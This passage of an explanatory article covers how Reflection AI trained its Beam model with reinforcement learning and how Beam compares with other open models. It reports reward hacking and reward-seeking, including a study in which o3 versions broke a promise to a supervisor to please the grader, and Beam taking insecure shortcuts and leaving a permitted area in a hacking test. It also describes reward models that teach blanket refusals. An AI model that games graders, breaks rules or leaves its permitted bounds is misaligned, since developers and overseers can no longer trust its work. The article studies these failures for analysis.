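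They then used 256 attempts per problem to find the limit of each model's ability, trained the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near that limit, and continued with RL. After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points above the base models. The teacher supplied the new methods and RL helped make them reliable, but a company building the strongest model has no stronger one to copy. Search could sometimes replace the teacher. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will almost certainly solve it within 5,000, if the developer has enough compute to run them and can check the answers.

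Researchers still disagree about whether RL can extend a model's range. Cai and colleagues cite other work in which longer, carefully controlled RL did so, and Lambert lists the question as open in *Lecture 5* of his post-training course. He also notes that many developers select problems that the model already solves in about 20% to 80% of attempts. This makes training efficient, but it may keep RL close to what the model can already do.

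The distinction between reliability and ability also becomes less clear in long tasks. A model that is right 98% of the time at each step would complete a 500-step task about once in 24,000 attempts, so it would nearly always fail all 256 attempts allowed by pass@256. At 99.9% per step, it would succeed 61% of the time. RL that only made each step more reliable would therefore give the model an ability it previously lacked in practice. Neither study tested tasks of this kind, and both used models much smaller than today's best.

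### The claim that the bet on RL has paid off

In an interview with Turing Post, Antonoglou claimed that Chinese labs and recent research had vindicated Reflection's bets on RL and open weights. Reflection had bet that RL would unlock the next set of capabilities. DeepSeek-R1 is good evidence for this, because R1-Zero's gains came from RL alone. Even if the base model could occasionally have solved the same problems, users need a model to solve them on the first attempt. DeepSeek also released the weights, which helps the case for open weights. But these were another company's results, so they support Reflection's choice of direction and are little evidence of its ability to follow it.

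R1's training also resembles AlphaGo's first two stages, imitation followed by RL, but not AlphaZero's loop of learning from its own tree search. The best evidence that this loop works for language comes from formal proofs.

R1 fits Antonoglou's broader idea of a policy improvement operator, but so would almost any method that uses extra computation to find better answers. Its success is therefore weaker evidence for Laskin's more specific view that language models were missing AlphaGo's kind of search.

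## Verifiable rewards, scaling after pretraining, and the Beam model

Laskin told Sequoia Capital that the fundamental problem for agents is the lack of a ground-truth reward, an exact measure of success such as the result of a Go game. Most computer work has no such reward. Even code that passes its unit tests can be wrong, because the tests check only part of what the code should do.

Antonoglou suggested using reward models where no exact check exists, but Laskin described how they can fail. Developers who want a chatbot to decline some sensitive requests might train the reward model on examples of good refusals. If they include no sensitive questions that the chatbot should answer, the reward model may score every refusal highly. Trained on those scores, the policy eventually stops answering any questions.

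Laskin said this also limits search. Planning ten moves ahead doesn't help a chess player who judges every position badly. Similarly, a policy trained on a noisy reward model learns to exploit the model's errors before it can do any interesting search.

### How errors in the check limit learning

A checker that works well on easy problems can accept mostly wrong answers on hard ones. Suppose it passes every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the model succeeds in 20% of its attempts, 1,000 attempts produce 200 right answers and 40 wrong ones that pass, so 83% of the accepted answers are right. At a 1% success rate, 1,000 attempts produce 10 right answers and about 50 wrong ones that pass, so only 17% of the accepted answers are right. To raise that share to 90%, the checker could pass only about one in 900 wrong answers.

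Running thousands of attempts at a very hard problem helps only if the check on the answers is extremely accurate. RL can also make wrong answers that pass the check more common over time, since they earn the same reward as right ones.

Laskin cited *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, as a study of this fundamental problem. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) says that reward scores keep improving while the actual quality of the answers stagnates or declines. According to Laskin, Gao and colleagues found this effect at every scale and with every algorithm they tried, so using a larger model alone doesn't solve the problem.

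### Reward-seeking

A model can also learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct throughout training. It may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader (the program or model that scores its work) will reward, which researchers call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves just like one that has learned the intended goal.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in an RL run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. They used documents rather than stating the preferences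 in the prompt because the model might have disbelieved the prompt or recognised a test.

Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they said it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during RL. These were not the models OpenAI released, and safety training might reduce the effect, though Højmark and colleagues doubt that standard methods would be enough.

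They expect reward-seeking to increase with more RL because it is a general strategy that scores well in many environments. *Physics of RL* makes a similar prediction from a simple mathematical model, in which more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. AlphaZero didn't have this problem because its reward for winning was exactly what its designers wanted. Language agents need varied training to become general, but that variety may also teach them to focus on the grader.

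### Base models and long tasks

Reflection decided to pretrain its own models partly because, as Antonoglou told Turing Post, Meta's Llama 4 was not a particularly strong model to start RL from. Pretraining required much more computing power, and the company raised over $2 billion in October 2025 to pay for it.

Controlling both stages also lets the company make pretraining "RL-aware", by choosing data that gets the most from the RL that follows. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an example. After pretraining and a further stage focused on long documents, code and worked problems, Beam's base model scored 63.7% on AIME 2026, compared with 11.5% for the best of three other open base models. It also fixed 49.2% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified, so RL had many successes to reinforce from the start.

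Antonoglou told Turing Post that the most important question in RL is how to scale it, particularly how to assign credit correctly as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent succeeds in 50% of its attempts, and one good early decision raises this to 52%. If the only reward is a pass or fail at the end, it takes about 5,000 attempts with that decision and 5,000 without it to distinguish the benefit from chance. At 12 minutes each, the median for Beam's rollouts, those 10,000 attempts would take 2,000 hours in total. A network needs fewer attempts in practice because it can apply what it learns to similar tasks. But as tasks get longer, it becomes harder to tell from the final result whether any single step helped.

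Reflection AI describes no method for assigning credit to individual steps in Beam's training. It dealt with long tasks mainly by running a very large number of them. About 2% of rollouts took over an hour, and a few took more than six. The system didn't wait for these to finish before updating the model, so a single rollout could include output from several versions of the model.

### How Reflection trained Beam

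Beam is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers consist of many small networks, only a few of which run for each token, so it uses 23.4 billion of its 501.3 billion parameters at a time. Reflection pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens and then trained two copies separately, one on reasoning, programming and other long tasks, and the other on conversation, instruction-following and safety. The final model generated its own answers and learned to match the word probabilities of whichever copy was better suited to the task.

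The first copy briefly imitated successful attempts by an earlier version of the model. It then went through the main RL run, which used an algorithm similar to DeepSeek-R1's GRPO.

The report describes neither tree search nor self-play in Beam's training. The closest thing to self-play was the preparation of some mathematics tasks, in which one model wrote problems, others tried to solve them, and the first model used the results to fix errors and remove shortcuts. But the report doesn't describe training that model to keep its problems difficult for Beam as Beam improved.

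Reflection collected several million tasks from public code, outside vendors and its own automated systems, and kept nearly one million. For many software tasks, it took a project as it stood before a real change and required tests that failed before it and passed after. For others, an agent removed a working feature and Beam had to rebuild it. Reflection discarded tasks on which nearly all attempts succeeded or nearly all failed, because these give GRPO little to compare.

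The rewards came from several kinds of check:

| Type of task | How the system decided the reward |
|---|---|
| Software engineering | Tests, then a judge model that looked for cheating |
| Mathematics | A program compared the final answer with the known one |
| Science | A judge model compared the answer with the known one |
| Competitive programming | The program had to pass every test |
| Web search | Text matching, then a judge model if the texts differed |
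| Reports, spreadsheets and presentations | A judge model scored the work against a list of criteria |

Only some of these can be verified the way the result of a Go game can. Several depend on a language model's judgement, even when the answer is known. The company excluded mathematics questions that asked for a proof, because it couldn't check proofs simply enough.

### The size of the RL run

According to the report's summary, the RL run used about 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips for four weeks and generated over 100 million rollouts. A later section lists a matching number of chips, up to 8,576 for running the model and 1,920 for updating it, but just over 80 million rollouts for the main run. The total exceeds 100 million only if it includes preliminary tests and the final merging of the two copies.

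Even 80 million is about 15 times the number of answers that DeepSeek's R1-Zero generated, and Beam's rollouts were often much longer. If all the chips had run for the full four weeks, they would have supplied about 7 million chip-hours, roughly twice as many as pretraining used. This fits the founders' belief that RL deserved much more investment. As in AlphaZero's training, most of the chips generated experience and far fewer updated the network.

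### Protecting the reward

Reflection took many precautions against reward hacking, which means earning the reward without properly doing the task. It tested Beam's code in a separate environment so Beam couldn't tamper with the tests, and removed later versions of each project that might reveal the solution. For terminal tasks, it had another agent try to earn the reward with incorrect work, and discarded every task where that agent succeeded. It also removed mathematics questions whose answers were easy to guess.

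During the run, a judge model examined software and terminal solutions that had passed their tests. If it found cheating, the solution received no more reward than a failed attempt of the same length. The company updated the judge's instructions as Beam found new ways to cheat. It also monitored Beam's written reasoning for signs of cheating but didn't penalise the reasoning directly, since doing so could have taught Beam to keep those signs out of its reasoning.

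Despite these measures, the finished model sometimes took improper shortcuts. The testing company Gray Swan gave it tasks that it could complete either honestly or by breaking a stated rule. Beam adopted an insecure fix in 6 of 44 attempts. In a hacking exercise, it always stayed within the permitted area when it could succeed there, but left it in four of five attempts when there was no other way to finish. Most of the tests had only five attempts, and they don't show whether RL caused the behaviour.

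The second copy of Beam, trained for conversation, depended more on reward models. In the first version of its training, its scores on a separate conversation test rose early and then collapsed as it exploited the reward model. Reflection then used a stronger reward model, fixed the exploits it found, and collected new human ratings every two weeks to check the reward model against people's judgement. In the final version, the scores rose throughout training. People preferred Beam's answers to those of GLM 5.2, a Chinese open model, 56.3% of the time.

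RL can also spread habits that nobody intended to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the spread of a trait to how closely it is associated with success. Reflection used a related formula to predict such changes:

dL/dt ≈ 2κη · g · π(1 − π)

Here π is the share of answers that show a habit, and L is the logarithm of π/(1 − π). g measures how much better those answers score than the others, and κη sets the speed of learning. A habit with a positive g spreads whether or not anyone wanted it. On this scale, it spreads about 25 times faster when half the answers show it than when 1% do. The company used these predictions to adjust its rewards and filters, which reduced unnecessary formatting and answers that followed a template.

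### The token penalty

Reflection wanted Beam to use fewer tokens, which makes each task cheaper, so it subtracted a length penalty from the reward. Antonoglou said in an interview for Marshall's *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (2026) that if a team applies the penalty naively, the model "will just learn to not solve the task".

Suppose success adds 1 to the reward, a full attempt subtracts 0.3, and giving up immediately subtracts almost nothing. A model with a success rate of p has an expected reward of p − 0.3 if it tries and about 0 if it gives up, so giving up is better unless the model succeeds more than 30% of the time. At a 10% success rate, each attempt loses 0.2 on average, so RL makes attempts less likely, and the model gets fewer chances to learn how to succeed.

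Antonoglou's solution was to run a very large amount of RL so that the model learned to solve tasks and be brief at the same time. This can work only if the model keeps trying long enough for its success rate to pass the threshold. A smaller penalty would help. So would avoiding tasks that are almost always too hard, as Reflection did. Beam also had an effort setting, so it could learn to write briefly when asked and still work at length on difficult problems.

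Reflection deliberately used the same kind of threshold to discourage guessing. On factual questions, a correct answer earned a reward of 1, admitting ignorance 0.5 and a wrong answer 0. Answering therefore raised the expected reward only when Beam was more than 50% likely to be right. In tests, this training reduced confident errors, while accuracy on questions the model already knew the answers to stayed about the same.

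Antonoglou told Marshall that "you don't give up anything" by penalising tokens. The technical report partly supports him, since RL produced higher scores on the coding benchmark DeepSWE at similar answer lengths. But that compares Beam before and after RL. To show that the penalty didn't reduce performance, Reflection would have to compare Beam with a model trained with the same RL but no penalty.

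### Gains during RL

Beam's scores on tests it hadn't trained on improved throughout the run, and Reflection AI saw no sign of a plateau. Beam solved 35% of DeepSWE tasks when the run was 79% complete and 41% at the end. The share of competitive-programming training tasks it solved reliably rose from about 10% to 70%.

Some skills also carried over to other kinds of work. Beam's score on BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure information online, rose from 50.1% to 57.9% while the RL run included no search tasks. Its software scores held steady while it trained only on mathematics, science and competitive programming.

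These results are better evidence for RL than a comparison with other companies' models, because Beam's size and pretraining stayed the same. But they don't isolate the effect of compute, because Reflection changed the mix of tasks five times and added harder software tasks when the run was 83% complete, between the two DeepSWE measurements above. The gains came from more RL with a supply of suitable new tasks, so we can't tell how far Beam would have improved by practising only the original ones. The run also falls short of Antonoglou's AlphaZero moment, since people kept adjusting the tasks and the checks.

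### Beam and the Chinese open models

Antonoglou had told Turing Post that he wanted Reflection's first models to be the best open models available. Beam did better than two other US models, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, on every software test for which the report gives their scores. But it was behind the best Chinese models.

The table gives scores in percent from the technical report. Parameters are in billions, and a dash means the report gives no score.

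| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-Bench Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | AutomationBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 501 | 23 | 43.3 | 80.1 | 66.1 | 36.0 | 39.3 |
| GLM 5.2 | 744 | 40 | 44.0 | 81.0 | 62.1 | 40.5 | 26.2 |
| GLM 5.3 | 744 | 40 | 61.0 | 88.2 | – | 42.3 | 48.2 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 2,400 | 95 | 51.0 | 86.6 | 67.7 | 43.6 | 39.8 |
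| Kimi K3 | 2,800 | 104 | 68.0 | 88.3 | – | 46.9 | 46.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 748 | 16 | 74.2 | 90.6 | – | 39.1 | 54.8 |

Beam roughly matched GLM 5.2 with a little over half the active parameters, which is a good result for a company's first open model. Size may explain part of Kimi K3's lead, but it can't explain all the differences in scores. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash uses fewer active parameters than Beam and scored 31 points higher on DeepSWE. GLM 5.3 is the same size as GLM 5.2 and scored 17 points higher. Differences in training data, methods or budgets could account for these gaps, and we can't tell from the scores alone how much of any gap is due to RL.

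Reflection's stronger claim is about efficiency. Antonoglou told Marshall that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, expected Beam to be among the most token-efficient open models for its level of intelligence. That was an early impression and didn't rank Beam's overall ability. He also said that Beam compared favourably with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but Marshall noted that Reflection's chart of scores against tokens left DeepSeek out. If compute per token is proportional to active parameters, each Beam token takes nearly 1.5 times as much compute as one from DeepSeek's model. Beam would therefore have to use about a third fewer tokens to match the DeepSeek model's compute per attempt, and it would still succeed on fewer DeepSWE attempts than DeepSeek's model.
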